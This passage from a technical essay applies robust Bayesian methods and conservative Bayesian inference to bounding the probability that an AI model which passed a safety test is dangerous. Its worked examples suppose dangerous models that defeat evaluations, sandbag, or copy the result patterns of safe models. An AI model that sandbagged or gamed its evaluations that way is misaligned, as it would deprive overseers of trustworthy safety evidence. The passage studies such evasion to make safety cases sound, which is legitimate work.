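Suppose there are 10,000 models. In both calculations, 9,500 of them follow the base model, and about 8,123 safe ones and 19 dangerous ones among these pass the test. The other 500 are all dangerous. Under prior contamination, the test works at its stated accuracy and catches 490 of those 500, so 10 pass, while under joint contamination all 500 pass.

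A developer might respond to a worrying bound by making the test stricter. The next table shows the effect of lowering the base model's miss rate (the probability that a dangerous model passes) while holding the pass rate for safe models at 95%.

| Miss rate in the base model | Base model alone | Upper bound, prior contamination | Upper bound, joint contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
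| 0.02 | 0.23% | 0.36% | 6.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.12% | 0.18% | 5.9% |
| 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

With prior contamination, the bound falls to zero as the test becomes stricter, for any ε below 1. With joint contamination, the bound cannot fall below 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.855 + 0.05), or 5.8%, because the contaminated share does not depend on the miss rate. If the base model treats errors as independent, a second pass cuts the prior-contamination bound from 0.36% to less than 0.01%, while the joint bound rises very slightly, to 6.1%.

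To reach 6.0% by contaminating the prior alone, an assessor would have to set ε at about 72%, which is too large to describe a small doubt about the test. Contaminating the prior represents an assessor who may be wrong about the model but is entirely right about the test, so it does not represent a compromised pipeline. A safety case that reports "robustness to 5% contamination" without identifying what is contaminated could mean either 0.36% or 6.0%.

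### Why the literature dwells on the prior

Robust Bayesian theory covers uncertainty in the likelihood as well as the prior. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* discusses classes of both, and *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* describes the general approach as pairing every prior in one class with every likelihood in another. But much of the worked theory concerns the prior, and Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, gives two reasons. The first is that statisticians see the prior as the weakest link. The second is that model selection and hypothesis testing deal more effectively with imprecision in the sampling model (the likelihood), although Pericchi considers that imprecision "typically more important".

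That division of labour is reasonable when a wrong sampling model can be detected from the data. For example, a statistician who assumed a normal distribution can see that the tails of the observations are too heavy. It is much less reasonable when the data are a single pass, which provides almost no information for choosing between models.

### What the joint bound does and does not cover

The 6.0% is close to the 5.6% that came from assigning a 5% probability of compromise entirely to dangerous models, but that calculation held the overall probability of danger at 10%. In the worst case of joint contamination, the contaminating 5% consists entirely of dangerous models and raises that probability to 14.5%, so the bound also allows for some error in the prior.

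The 5% class does not contain the earlier distribution, which gives "dangerous and fails" a probability of 0.049, half the base figure. At ε = 0.05, no outcome can lose more than a twentieth of its base probability. To include the earlier distribution, an assessor would have to raise ε to 0.5, and the upper bound would then be 54%. This hardly matters for the question at hand, since the 5% class has a higher worst posterior after a pass than the earlier distribution does. But it shows that ε limits the fraction by which each outcome's probability can fall below its base value, which is not the same as the probability of compromise.

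The 6.0% bound is little more than the 5% that the assessor put in, and it partly reflects that choice. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 1.4%, and at ε = 0.10 it is 11.7%, above the base prior of 10%. (A later section deals with breakdown contamination, the smallest ε at which a safety claim fails.) Passing the test still lowers the upper probability of danger, which at ε = 0.05 was 14.5% before the pass. Most of what remains is doubt about the pipeline, and only evidence that justifies a smaller ε or a narrower Q can reduce it.

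### Narrower sets of contaminations

When Q contains every distribution, the worst q always puts all its probability on a single state, which is a strange belief to hold about many quantities. Suppose an assessor's prior for a child's true score on an intelligence test is a bell curve around 100. The assessor may be unsure of the curve's exact shape, but is unlikely to suspect that 10% of the probability sits on one exact score.

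Berger and Berliner therefore also considered contaminations that are symmetric and unimodal (with a single peak), and contaminations that leave the whole prior unimodal. *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations* (Sivaganesan and Berger, 1989) derives the resulting ranges of posterior means, variances and probabilities. Sivaganesan later did the same for the probability of an interval when the contaminated prior must keep its peak in the same place. In his version of the intelligence test, the child scores 115 and ε is 0.1. If every prior in the class has a single peak and a median at 100, the probability that the true score is above 100 is between 89% and 91%. With no restriction on q, Huber's formulas give a wider range, 82% to 92%. In a reliability example, five electronic components last 6,500 hours in total, and the probability that the average life exceeds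 800 hours is between 91% and 96%.

Shape restrictions make the range much narrower, and they rest on an assumption that most assessors would accept. However, they don't apply to the running example, because a distribution over two states, "dangerous" and "safe", has no shape to restrict. If the assessor measured capability on a scale, a single-peak rule would rule out a lump of probability at the dangerous end, but it would still restrict only the prior. Opinions about a model's capability may vary smoothly, but that is no reason to think that tampering produces smooth errors in the results.

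Another approach is to fix the probabilities the assessor does know. In *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions* (Moreno, Martinez and Cano, 1996), the assessor divides the possible values into intervals and is sure of the probability of each, but not of how that probability is spread within it, so the contamination is partly known. In the paper's example, the unknown quantity is as likely to be negative as positive under the base prior, ε is 0.2, and the assessor has fixed the probabilities of a middle interval and two tails. When the observation is 0, the posterior probability that the quantity is negative can vary by 21 percentage points. Splitting the middle interval at zero, which fixes one more probability, reduces this range to about 9 points.

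How much extra knowledge narrows the range depends on which part of the prior it describes. Moreno and colleagues prove that the full range is at least as wide as the range from contaminating any single interval. When the observation is 1, contaminating the middle interval alone gives a range of 14 points, so more detail about the tails cannot bring the full range below 14. In an evaluation, the corresponding cell is "dangerous and passes". The upper bound depends mostly on how much contamination can land in that cell, so better knowledge of how safe models behave will barely reduce the bound.

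Fixing a probability can also introduce a strong assumption that is easy to miss. An assessor who is confident in the 10% prior might require every contamination to respect it, so that a tenth of the contaminated models are dangerous. The joint bound then falls from 6.0% to 0.84%. This requirement amounts to assuming that contamination is unrelated to danger, and that assumption accounts for nearly all of the drop.

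Moreno and colleagues offer a solution, though they designed it for a different purpose. They argue that ε should be allowed to vary because an assessor is usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its body. In their example, setting ε at 0 in the middle interval and 0.5 in the tails narrows the range from 21 points to 13. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the intervals keep their fixed probabilities only if ε is constant within each one. If the two intervals are "dangerous" and "safe", the assessor can keep the 10% prior and apply more contamination to dangerous models. Setting ε at 0.5 for dangerous models and 0 for safe ones gives an upper bound of 5.6%. This is the same as the earlier danger-dependent case, with δ equal to the ε for dangerous models.

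| What the assessor lets vary | Upper probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| Prior only, ε = 0.05 | 0.36% |
| State and result, ε = 0.05, danger held at 10% in every contamination | 0.84% |
| Results of dangerous models only, ε = 0.5 | 5.6% |
| State and result, ε = 0.05, no restriction | 6.0% |

### Letting the data pick the contamination

Some assessors would rather end with one prior than with a range. Berger and Berliner focused mostly on a method for this, the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the state that makes the data most probable, while the Type-II version picks, from the class of priors, the one that makes the data most probable. The assessor then uses that prior as if they had chosen it before seeing the data.

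The method is useful when the data are sound and the prior is doubtful. Suppose the model fails the test, which is evidence of danger. The method then uses the contamination of the prior that makes a failure most probable, and that contamination puts all its weight on danger. This raises the prior probability of danger to 14.5% and the posterior to 77%, compared with a posterior of 69% from the base prior.

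After a pass it moves the other way. Safe models pass with probability 0.95 and dangerous ones with probability 0.02, so the chosen q puts all its weight on safety. The prior probability of danger drops to 9.5%, and the posterior is 0.22%, which is the *lower* bound of the range. An assessor who adopted the class as a precaution would therefore get the most optimistic posterior in the range. A model that passed by sandbagging would also have lowered the assessor's prior probability that it is dangerous.

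In ordinary problems, restrictions can keep the method from choosing a prior that fits the data too closely. Peña and Berger, in *Restricted Type II Maximum Likelihood Priors*, estimate the spread of a prior from the data but require the result to be at least as vague as a conventional prior. This does not protect against falsified data, because the assessor still assumes the record is accurate when choosing the prior.

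Joint contamination doesn't fix the method. Any contamination that consists wholly of passes raises the probability of a pass to 0.864, the highest possible value, whether the models that pass are dangerous or safe. These contaminations therefore tie, even though their posterior probabilities of danger range from 0.22% to 6.0%.

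## Total variation, density-ratio and divergence neighbourhoods

Under epsilon-contamination, no outcome can lose more than a fixed fraction of its base probability, but an assessor may have no particular reason to believe this limit holds. The assessor can instead choose a measure of distance between distributions and a radius, and admit every distribution within that radius of the base model.

The choice of distance reflects the kind of error the assessor is worried about. In the running example, three common distances, all with modest-looking settings, give bounds ranging from 0.37% to 6.1%.

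### Total variation: any error, in a few cases

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

When there are finitely many outcomes, the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the amount of probability that must move between outcomes to turn P into Q. The total variation ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the base distribution.

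A total variation neighbourhood of radius 0.05 around the prior lets the probability of danger rise from 0.10 to 0.15. If the test's error rates are known, the upper probability of danger after a pass is then 0.003 ÷ 0.8105, or 0.37%. If the neighbourhood is instead around the joint distribution of state and result, the worst case moves 0.05 of probability from "safe and passes" to "dangerous and passes", and the upper probability becomes (0.002 + 0.05) ÷ 0.857, or 6.1%.

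These figures are close to the 0.36% and 6.0% from 5% contamination. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, explains that the contamination class always lies inside the total variation ball of the same size and is usually smaller. The ball allows all the added probability to come from a single outcome.

That extra freedom makes the ball useful for modelling tampering. In the earlier case where half of all dangerous models defeat the test, 0.049 of the probability moves from "dangerous and fails" to "dangerous and passes". The ball of radius 0.05 includes the resulting distribution, but the 5% contamination class does not. More generally, if the base model correctly describes what a sound pipeline would record, and compromise changes the record for at most 5% of models, then the true distribution is within 0.05 of the base, whichever models are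 affected. The assessor can therefore read the radius as a limit on the share of false records.

Confidence in the prior lowers the bound much less here than it did under contamination. Fixing the probability of danger at 10% in every contaminating distribution cut the earlier bound from 6.0% to 0.84%. In the total variation ball, the same restriction cuts the bound only from 6.1% to 5.7%, because the worst-case distribution can still shift probability from dangerous models that fail the evaluation to dangerous models that pass it.

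### Density ratios: a limited error, in every case

A density-ratio class limits how far the odds between any two outcomes can move. For a factor k, it contains every distribution Q such that, for all outcomes x and y,

Q(x) ÷ Q(y) ≤ k × P₀(x) ÷ P₀(y)

For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities. Sivaganesan traces this type of class, also called a density band, to a 1981 paper by DeRobertis and Hartigan. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose also requires every prior to be symmetric with a single peak, but finds that the results do not extend well to several unknown quantities.

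In the running example, the base odds of danger after a pass are 0.002:0.855. A factor of 2 raises them to 0.004:0.855, which gives an upper probability of 0.47%. The result is the same whether the assessor applies the factor to the prior or to the joint distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so doubling the prior odds also doubles the posterior odds.

This class describes errors that may affect every case but are limited in size. For example, the prior may be somewhat too low, or weak elicitation may let through nearly twice as many dangerous models as the assessor thought. The class poorly describes a pipeline that a model can defeat outright. To reach 6%, k would have to be about 27. If the miss rate alone were wrong by that factor, dangerous models would pass more than half the time instead of 2% of the time.

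Even "a factor of 2" is ambiguous. A related class keeps each *probability* between half and twice its base value. One outcome's probability can rise while another's falls, so the odds can change by more than a factor of 2. The upper probability of danger under this class is 0.56%.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence: a limit on the average error

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of Q(x) × ln[Q(x) ÷ P(x)]

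Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability for an outcome to P's, weighted by Q's probability for that outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence measures how quickly data would reveal the difference between the two distributions. If Q is true and the divergence is 0.05 nats, each independent observation adds 0.05 on average to the logarithm of the evidence for Q over P, so it would take about 60 observations to reach odds of 20 to 1.

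An assessor can put a ball of this kind directly around the posterior, which expresses doubt about the final answer without tracing the doubt to the prior or the test. Let p be the base posterior of 0.23%. The upper bound is the largest t for which

t × ln(t ÷ p) + (1 − t) × ln[(1 − t) ÷ (1 − p)] ≤ 0.05

and the solution is about 3.0%. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ. With the order reversed, the same radius gives 5.8%.

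A ball around the prior or the joint distribution gives a different result again:

| Set of distributions | Upper bound, set around the prior | Upper bound, set around the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.05 | 0.37% | 6.1% |
| Density ratio, factor 2 | 0.47% | 0.47% |
| Kullback–Leibler, 0.05 nats | 0.55% | 3.4% |

The radii are in different units, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods by caution. A total variation radius measures probability, a density-ratio factor multiplies the odds, and a Kullback–Leibler radius measures information. The worst distribution in the total variation ball of radius 0.05 is 0.12 nats from the base, so a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.05 nats excludes it.

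By Pinsker's inequality, which Sprungk quotes, twice the square of the total variation distance is at most the divergence, so a divergence of at most 0.05 nats means a total variation distance of at most 0.16. A small total variation distance does not limit the divergence, which can still be infinite.

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) shows how to convert a practical error size into nats. For a roughly fair coin, an error that shifts the proportion of heads by s corresponds to about 2s² nats. A shift of two percentage points is therefore 0.0008 nats, while 0.05 nats allows a shift of about 16 points, so an assessor who chose 0.05 nats by mistaking it for 5% would allow a much larger error than intended.

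### Adding probability and rescaling it

Total variation balls and unrestricted contamination classes are additive, meaning they can put a fixed amount of probability on any outcome, however unlikely it is under the base model. Density-ratio classes are multiplicative, so they can only rescale the probability the base model already assigns. The next table shows how this matters when the developer claims a stricter test, by lowering the base model's miss rate while holding the radii fixed. The density-ratio factor is set to 27 so that all the bounds except the Kullback–Leibler one start near 6%.

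| Miss rate in the base model | Total variation, 0.05 around the joint distribution | Kullback–Leibler, 0.05 nats around the posterior | Density ratio, factor 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.002 | 5.9% | 1.6% | 0.63% |
| 0.0002 | 5.9% | 0.99% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |

The density-ratio bound is nearly proportional to the claimed miss rate, so if that rate is wrong, the bound will be wrong too. A developer who wrongly believes that the test never misses would get an upper bound of zero for any k. This dependence is reasonable when the error is a bias of known strength in a process the assessor otherwise understands, but not when the error is tampering, which may produce outcomes that are almost impossible under the base model, at a rate unrelated to the base model's figure.

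The Kullback–Leibler ball falls between the total variation and density-ratio neighbourhoods. It can raise an unlikely outcome by a much larger factor than a likely one, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the factor. In the table, cutting the miss rate a hundredfold lowers the Kullback–Leibler bound only threefold. But an outcome with base probability zero must stay at zero, since giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

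*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* argues that closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence could be a strong assumption when certifying a critical system, because it rules out distributions that have no outcomes in common with the model. The paper adds that discrete data cannot test this assumption.

Repeated tests increase the difference between the sets. If errors are independent, as in the base model, a second pass cuts the density-ratio bound for k = 27 from 5.9% to 0.13%, provided the same factor covers both results together. The total variation bound rises slightly, to 6.2%. To keep the density-ratio bound at 6% after two passes, k must be about 1,300. A fixed factor therefore assumes that the error does not build up across tests, which would be false for a model that defeats every test.

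### When a tiny neighbourhood allows almost any answer

One weakness of additive sets is brittleness. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) showed in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that, under certain conditions, an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a model can contain distributions that lead to almost any posterior conclusion.

In their simplest example, an analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on [0, 1] from one observation, 0.5, recorded to within a small margin of error. The first model is a family of smooth distributions indexed by a parameter between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior on the parameter. After the observation, the estimated mean is 0.5.

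The second model is the same as the first except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where every distribution with a parameter below 0.999 has its density cut by a factor of a billion. Narrowing the gap brings the two models arbitrarily close in total variation. But if the recorded observation lies wholly inside the gap, only distributions with parameters above 0.999 are at all likely to have produced it, and their means are close to 1. The estimate therefore jumps from one half to nearly 1, and a similar gap could move it to nearly 0.

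The general theorem needs three conditions:

- The neighbourhood uses total variation or the Prokhorov metric, a weaker distance that also treats small shifts in the values as small.
- The data are fine-grained enough that every distribution in the base model gives the exact observation very little probability.
- The analyst takes the worst case after seeing the data.

Under these conditions, the posterior range covers everything the prior allowed, no matter how many observations are collected at the same fine resolution.

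A second result assumes partial knowledge instead of closeness. An analyst might specify the distribution of the first few moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) and leave the rest open. At fine enough resolution, the posterior estimate of the mean can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The resolution needed depends on how many moments the analyst fixes. For one version of this problem with a single observation, a formula from Owhadi and colleagues guarantees an upper bound of at least 0.9 at a resolution of about one part in a million when one moment is fixed, and about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ when three are. The formula gives sufficient resolutions, so brittleness may also appear at coarser ones.

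A single pass or fail does not meet the second condition because it has only two possible values, and Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The theorem therefore does not apply to the 6.1% bound. However, a detailed record can produce much the same effect, even though it also has a finite number of possible values.

Suppose the evaluators run the test 50 times, a clean pipeline makes its errors independently, and the model fails on three particular runs. The probability that a safe model would produce that exact sequence is about 1 in 90,000. A total variation ball of radius about 0.00001 around the joint distribution of state and full sequence is large enough to move all of this probability from "safe" to "dangerous". The upper probability of danger given this sequence is then 100%.

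A safe model has a 96% chance of passing at least 45 of the 50 runs. If the assessor records only that the model did so, the upper probability of danger is 5.8% with a radius of 0.05. The full sequence contains more information but gives a useless bound. Statisticians call this dilation, meaning that the range of probabilities is wider after the evidence than before.

### Replies to the brittleness results

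An obvious objection is that the worst distributions are absurd, since nobody believes in a gap that happens to surround the data point. Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst cases in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole method. They also argue that these distributions are not isolated cases, because the number of directions in which the answer is unstable grows with the number of observations.

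To support this, they try to repair the problem by limiting how unlikely any distribution in the model can make the data. In their example, the upper estimate before any data is one half. If every distribution must give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value, the upper estimate after the data is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/α²), which is 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 10. At α = 1 it stays at one half, but all the distributions then fit the data equally well, so nothing can be learned.

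This constraint is multiplicative and lets the odds move by a factor of α². If the tolerance applies to each observation separately, the factors compound. A tolerance of 10% per observation gives an upper estimate of 0.87 after ten observations and more than 0.999 after fifty. In the running example, a clean pass changes the odds by a factor of 47.5, so it can still be informative under a large tolerance.

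The absurdity objection is also stronger against the 50-run example than against the single pass. The bound reaches 100% only if the assessor supposes that dangerous models account for all the probability of the one sequence that happened to appear. A model trying to look safe would more plausibly copy the whole range of sequences that safe models produce. If 5% of all models did this, any such sequence would leave the probability of danger between 5% and 6%. An assessor can defend this kind of restriction but must state it, because without it the bound would reach 100%.

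In the blog post *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, which updates the earlier work, Owhadi and Scovel consider random instead of fixed data and find that a tiny change in the prior near the truth can determine whether beliefs ever converge on it. Christian Hennig commented that analysts could avoid priors that exclude a serious possibility. Owhadi and Scovel agreed for cases where the possible parameters form a bounded, closed set and the model includes the truth. If the model leaves out the truth, they replied, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior may not be robust. This may apply to a base model that makes no allowance for compromised evaluations.

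Unlike the brittleness papers, Sprungk finds that posteriors are stable. He proves that, for fixed data, the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between the priors, where Z is the probability of the data under the base model. He argues that this does not conflict with the brittleness results, because they measure a change in the likelihood differently. In the brittleness theorem, two models are close if they mostly agree across all possible data, even if they disagree sharply about the observed data, whereas Sprungk compares them only at the observed data.

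Sprungk's bound guarantees less as the data become less probable, because its factor 2/Z grows without limit. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove lower bounds and conclude that sensitivity itself generally increases as Z falls. In the running example Z is 0.857, and by Sprungk's formula a change of 0.05 in the prior can move the posterior by at most 11.7 percentage points. The actual movement is at most 0.14 points, so a valid stability guarantee can still be too loose to use as a safety bound.

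The most practical reply is to use coarser data. David Rohde suggested this in the comments on the blog post, and Owhadi and Scovel agreed that dividing the possible values into large enough intervals restores robustness. However, the analyst can then no longer converge exactly on the truth.

Miller and Dunson developed a method along these lines. They condition on the event that uncorrupted data would have been close to the observed data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than on the exact data. In one example, they test whether a coin is fair when slight corruption makes it appear to land heads 51% of the time. Under ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability that the coin is unfair approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows. The coarsened version, set to tolerate a shift of about two percentage points, continues to favour a fair coin, but it rejects fairness when the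 apparent rate is 56%. In this example, the method in effect caps the weight of the data at 1,250 tosses.

According to *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017), it was still an open research question whether coarsening works in general. In AI evaluations, coarsening can handle a grader that is occasionally wrong, because it assumes that corruption moves the data only slightly. But a sandbagging model can change every result in the record, and no small neighbourhood of that record contains the results it would have produced at full effort.

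## Conservative Bayesian inference from a few supported beliefs

The sets of priors described so far surround a complete base model, which engineers who assess safety-critical software often can't supply. They may have good evidence for a single statement, such as 90% confidence that a program fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, but no basis for describing the rest of the distribution. (A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act.) In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, then finds the worst posterior that any prior consistent with those beliefs can produce.

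In CBI, the unknown quantity is usually a failure rate, which can take any value from 0 to 1, rather than a yes-or-no hypothesis like D. CBI's set of priors is closely related to the class that Moreno and colleagues studied, but with ε set to 1, so the only restrictions on the prior are the probabilities the assessor has fixed for a few intervals.

### From a reactor licence to self-driving cars

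The method grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Industry experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger reliability claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the revised figure. At one stage people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as the true rate.

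In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked whether such reasoning could ever be justified. They considered an expert whose only belief is that the failure rate is at most y, held with confidence 1 − x. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts probability 1 − x on a rate of exactly y and probability x on certain failure. The probability of failure on the next demand is then y(1 − x) + x. If y is 1 in 10,000, the expert must be 99.91% confident in that bound to bring this probability down to 1 in 1,000, so this reasoning is nearly useless before any testing.

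Testing helps quickly, because even one demand without a failure rules out a program that always fails. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 1.05% before testing and 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure. More testing can never bring it below 0.05%, because the prior may assign no probability to rates lower than that.

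An expert can remove this floor by adding a belief that the program may have no faults. If the same expert puts the probability of that at one half, 1,000 clean demands bring the worst case down to 0.019%. Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally verified program might be perfect than to estimate an extremely small failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later applied the method to the probability of perfection itself in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*.

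The early methods covered only tests without failures, which suited nuclear protection systems. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extended them to records that include failures, because AI systems do fail in operation.

### The simplest case

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The developer claims only that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The system then completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. How confident must the assessor be in the developer's claim?

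A system with failure rate x survives n trials with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. To make confidence in the claim as low as possible, an adversary who chooses the prior has two decisions to make:

- The 0.9 must stay at or below 1 in 10,000. The adversary puts all of it at exactly 1 in 10,000, where the clean record is least probable and so gives these good systems the least credit.
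- The other 0.1 may go anywhere above 1 in 10,000. The adversary puts it just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the clean record is as probable as a false claim allows.

This two-point prior is the worst case. In general, let θ be the prior confidence, g the rate it refers to (the engineering goal) and p the claimed bound, which is higher than g. The lowest possible confidence in the claim after n clean trials is

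θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that allows for failures. In the example, (0.9999)³⁰⁰⁰ is 0.741 and (0.999)³⁰⁰⁰ is 0.0497, so the worst-case confidence is 0.6667 ÷ (0.6667 + 0.0050), or 99.3%. Of 10,000 such systems, 9,000 would be good and 1,000 bad. About 6,667 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones would survive the trials. (Strictly, the second point must lie above 1 in 1,000, so priors can come as close as one likes to the worst case without reaching it.)

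The amount of testing required depends heavily on prior confidence. With θ = 0.9, 830 clean trials are enough for 95% confidence, but with θ = 0.1 it takes 5,710. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars. A widely cited RAND study, which used classical statistics and no prior, found that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the cars were as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, CBI requires 69 million miles, and with 10% prior confidence it requires 476 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes CBI because an assessor who already has fairly high confidence may be able to use it to reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

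The assessor therefore needs a good source for the 0.9. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and proved free of safety faults after long use. They also expect support from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A developer of a new frontier model has few comparable systems with long records, and CBI offers no substitute for them. Even unlimited clean testing cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal. In the example, worst-case confidence in a rate of 1 in 20,000 is zero, because the stated belief allows every good system to have a rate of 1 in 10,000.

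A single failure can greatly reduce worst-case confidence. Suppose that one of the 3,000 trials failed, and that the assessor is also certain the failure rate is at least 1 in a million. The adversary now places the 0.9 prior probability at a rate of 1 in a million. Systems that good would hardly ever produce a failure, so the failure is strong evidence that this system is not one of them. Worst-case confidence in the claim drops from 99.3% to 15%, and without the lower limit on the failure rate it would drop to zero. This looks perverse, since the adversary weakens the claim by assuming that good systems are better than required. The assessor can prevent the drop only with further evidence, for example that many good systems have failure rates close to the goal.

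### Changing the system after testing

AI developers update their models often, so the tests may have been run on an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues handle this case by giving each version its own unknown failure rate and using a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Establishing the claim for the old version took 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no further testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied to the old version, and it supports the claim for the new one only through the comparison between them.

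Beyond some point, more success with the old version lowers the worst-case confidence that the new version meets the claimed bound. The adversary can assign the doubt about the comparison to a world in which the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the bound, and a very long clean record for the old version makes that world more probable.

### The worst case for future performance

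Users of a system may care more about whether it will handle its next thousand demands without failing than about its failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a lower bound on the probability that it will, for any number of stated beliefs about the failure rate. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives each a probability. The paper's theorem then gives the lowest probability, over all priors that match these beliefs, that the system will handle the next m demands without a failure, given its record of successes and failures.

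As in the simplest case, the worst prior puts each interval's probability on a single point, but these points are hard to find. A higher failure rate makes future failures more likely, but it also makes a clean record less probable, so Bayes' rule gives it less weight. The most damaging rate therefore lies between the extremes. A rate lowers the overall probability of future success only if systems with that rate have a lower chance of success than that overall probability, so the most damaging rate depends on the number the assessor is trying to find.

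The solution is a fixed point, a value that the calculation returns unchanged. The assessor guesses the answer, finds the most damaging rate for that guess, computes the answer that follows from that rate, and repeats the process with the new answer as the guess. Suppose the assessor again has the 90% belief and 3,000 clean trials, and wants the probability that the system gets through the next 1,000 trials. With a guess of 95%, the most damaging rate is about 3.4 in 10,000, which gives an answer of 89.49%. With 89.49% as the guess, the rate is about 4 in 10,000 and the answer is 89.47%, which further repetition doesn't change. If the system were certain to be good, with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 90.5%.

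Salako and Muhammad describe the most damaging rate as an attractor. If the record contains no failures, the worst prior places each interval's probability as close to the attractor as the interval allows. If the record includes failures, a second point, a little below the observed failure frequency, repels probability. A rate there would explain the record well and still imply good performance, so the worst prior places probability away from it.

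Under the theorem, an assessor who has divided the failure rates into only two intervals gets a worst-case probability of zero after any failure, however many successes there are. The lower interval includes a rate of zero, which a failure rules out, so the adversary puts all of that interval's probability there and the failure eliminates it. The adversary can then move the remaining probability towards certain failure. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, arguing that it shows the assessor's evidence was too weak to exclude an unfavourable conclusion. To avoid this result, the assessor needs at least three intervals, which in practice means evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

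Salako and Muhammad also measure how much the hidden assumptions in an ordinary prior can affect the result. With a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all failure rates, 4,602 clean demands are needed for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The required number rises to 46,861. The whole difference comes from the even spread within each interval, which assessors often assume for mathematical convenience. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the CBI answer approaches the ordinary one.

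### Conservative for one claim, optimistic for another

The two examples use the same belief and the same 3,000 trials, but their worst priors differ. For the claim about the failure rate, the worst prior places the doubtful 0.1 just above 1 in 1,000. For future performance, it places the 0.1 at about 4 in 10,000. An assessor who reused the second prior for the first claim would conclude with 100% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, because that prior puts no probability above it. The correct worst case is 99.3%. Reusing the first prior for future performance would give a 90.1% probability of completing the next 1,000 trials without failure, compared with a true worst case of 89.5%.

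Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always err towards optimism. The worst prior for a claim gives the lowest confidence in it that the stated beliefs allow, so any other permitted prior gives at least as much. The statement "We used a conservative prior" is therefore incomplete in a safety case unless the developer names the claim for which the prior is conservative. The worst prior also depends on the observations and the statistical model, so the assessor has to find it again when either changes.

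Salako and Muhammad agree that nobody believes a system's failure rate must be one of the two exact values in the worst prior. They treat the constraints as the assessor's beliefs, and use the worst prior only to find the most cautious reading of the evidence that those constraints permit.

They also separate conservatism from robustness. In a robust analysis, the assessor wants a small gap between the lowest and highest posterior probabilities. In a conservative analysis, the assessor checks only whether the worst value is acceptable, which makes CBI a special case of a worst-case decision rule. A result can pass either test and fail the other. In the 3,000-trial example, confidence in the claim ranges from 99.3% to 100%, which is a narrow range but unacceptable to a regulator who requires 99.9%. Before any trials, the range is 90% to 100%, which is much less robust but would satisfy someone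 who needed only 85%.

### When one trial affects the next

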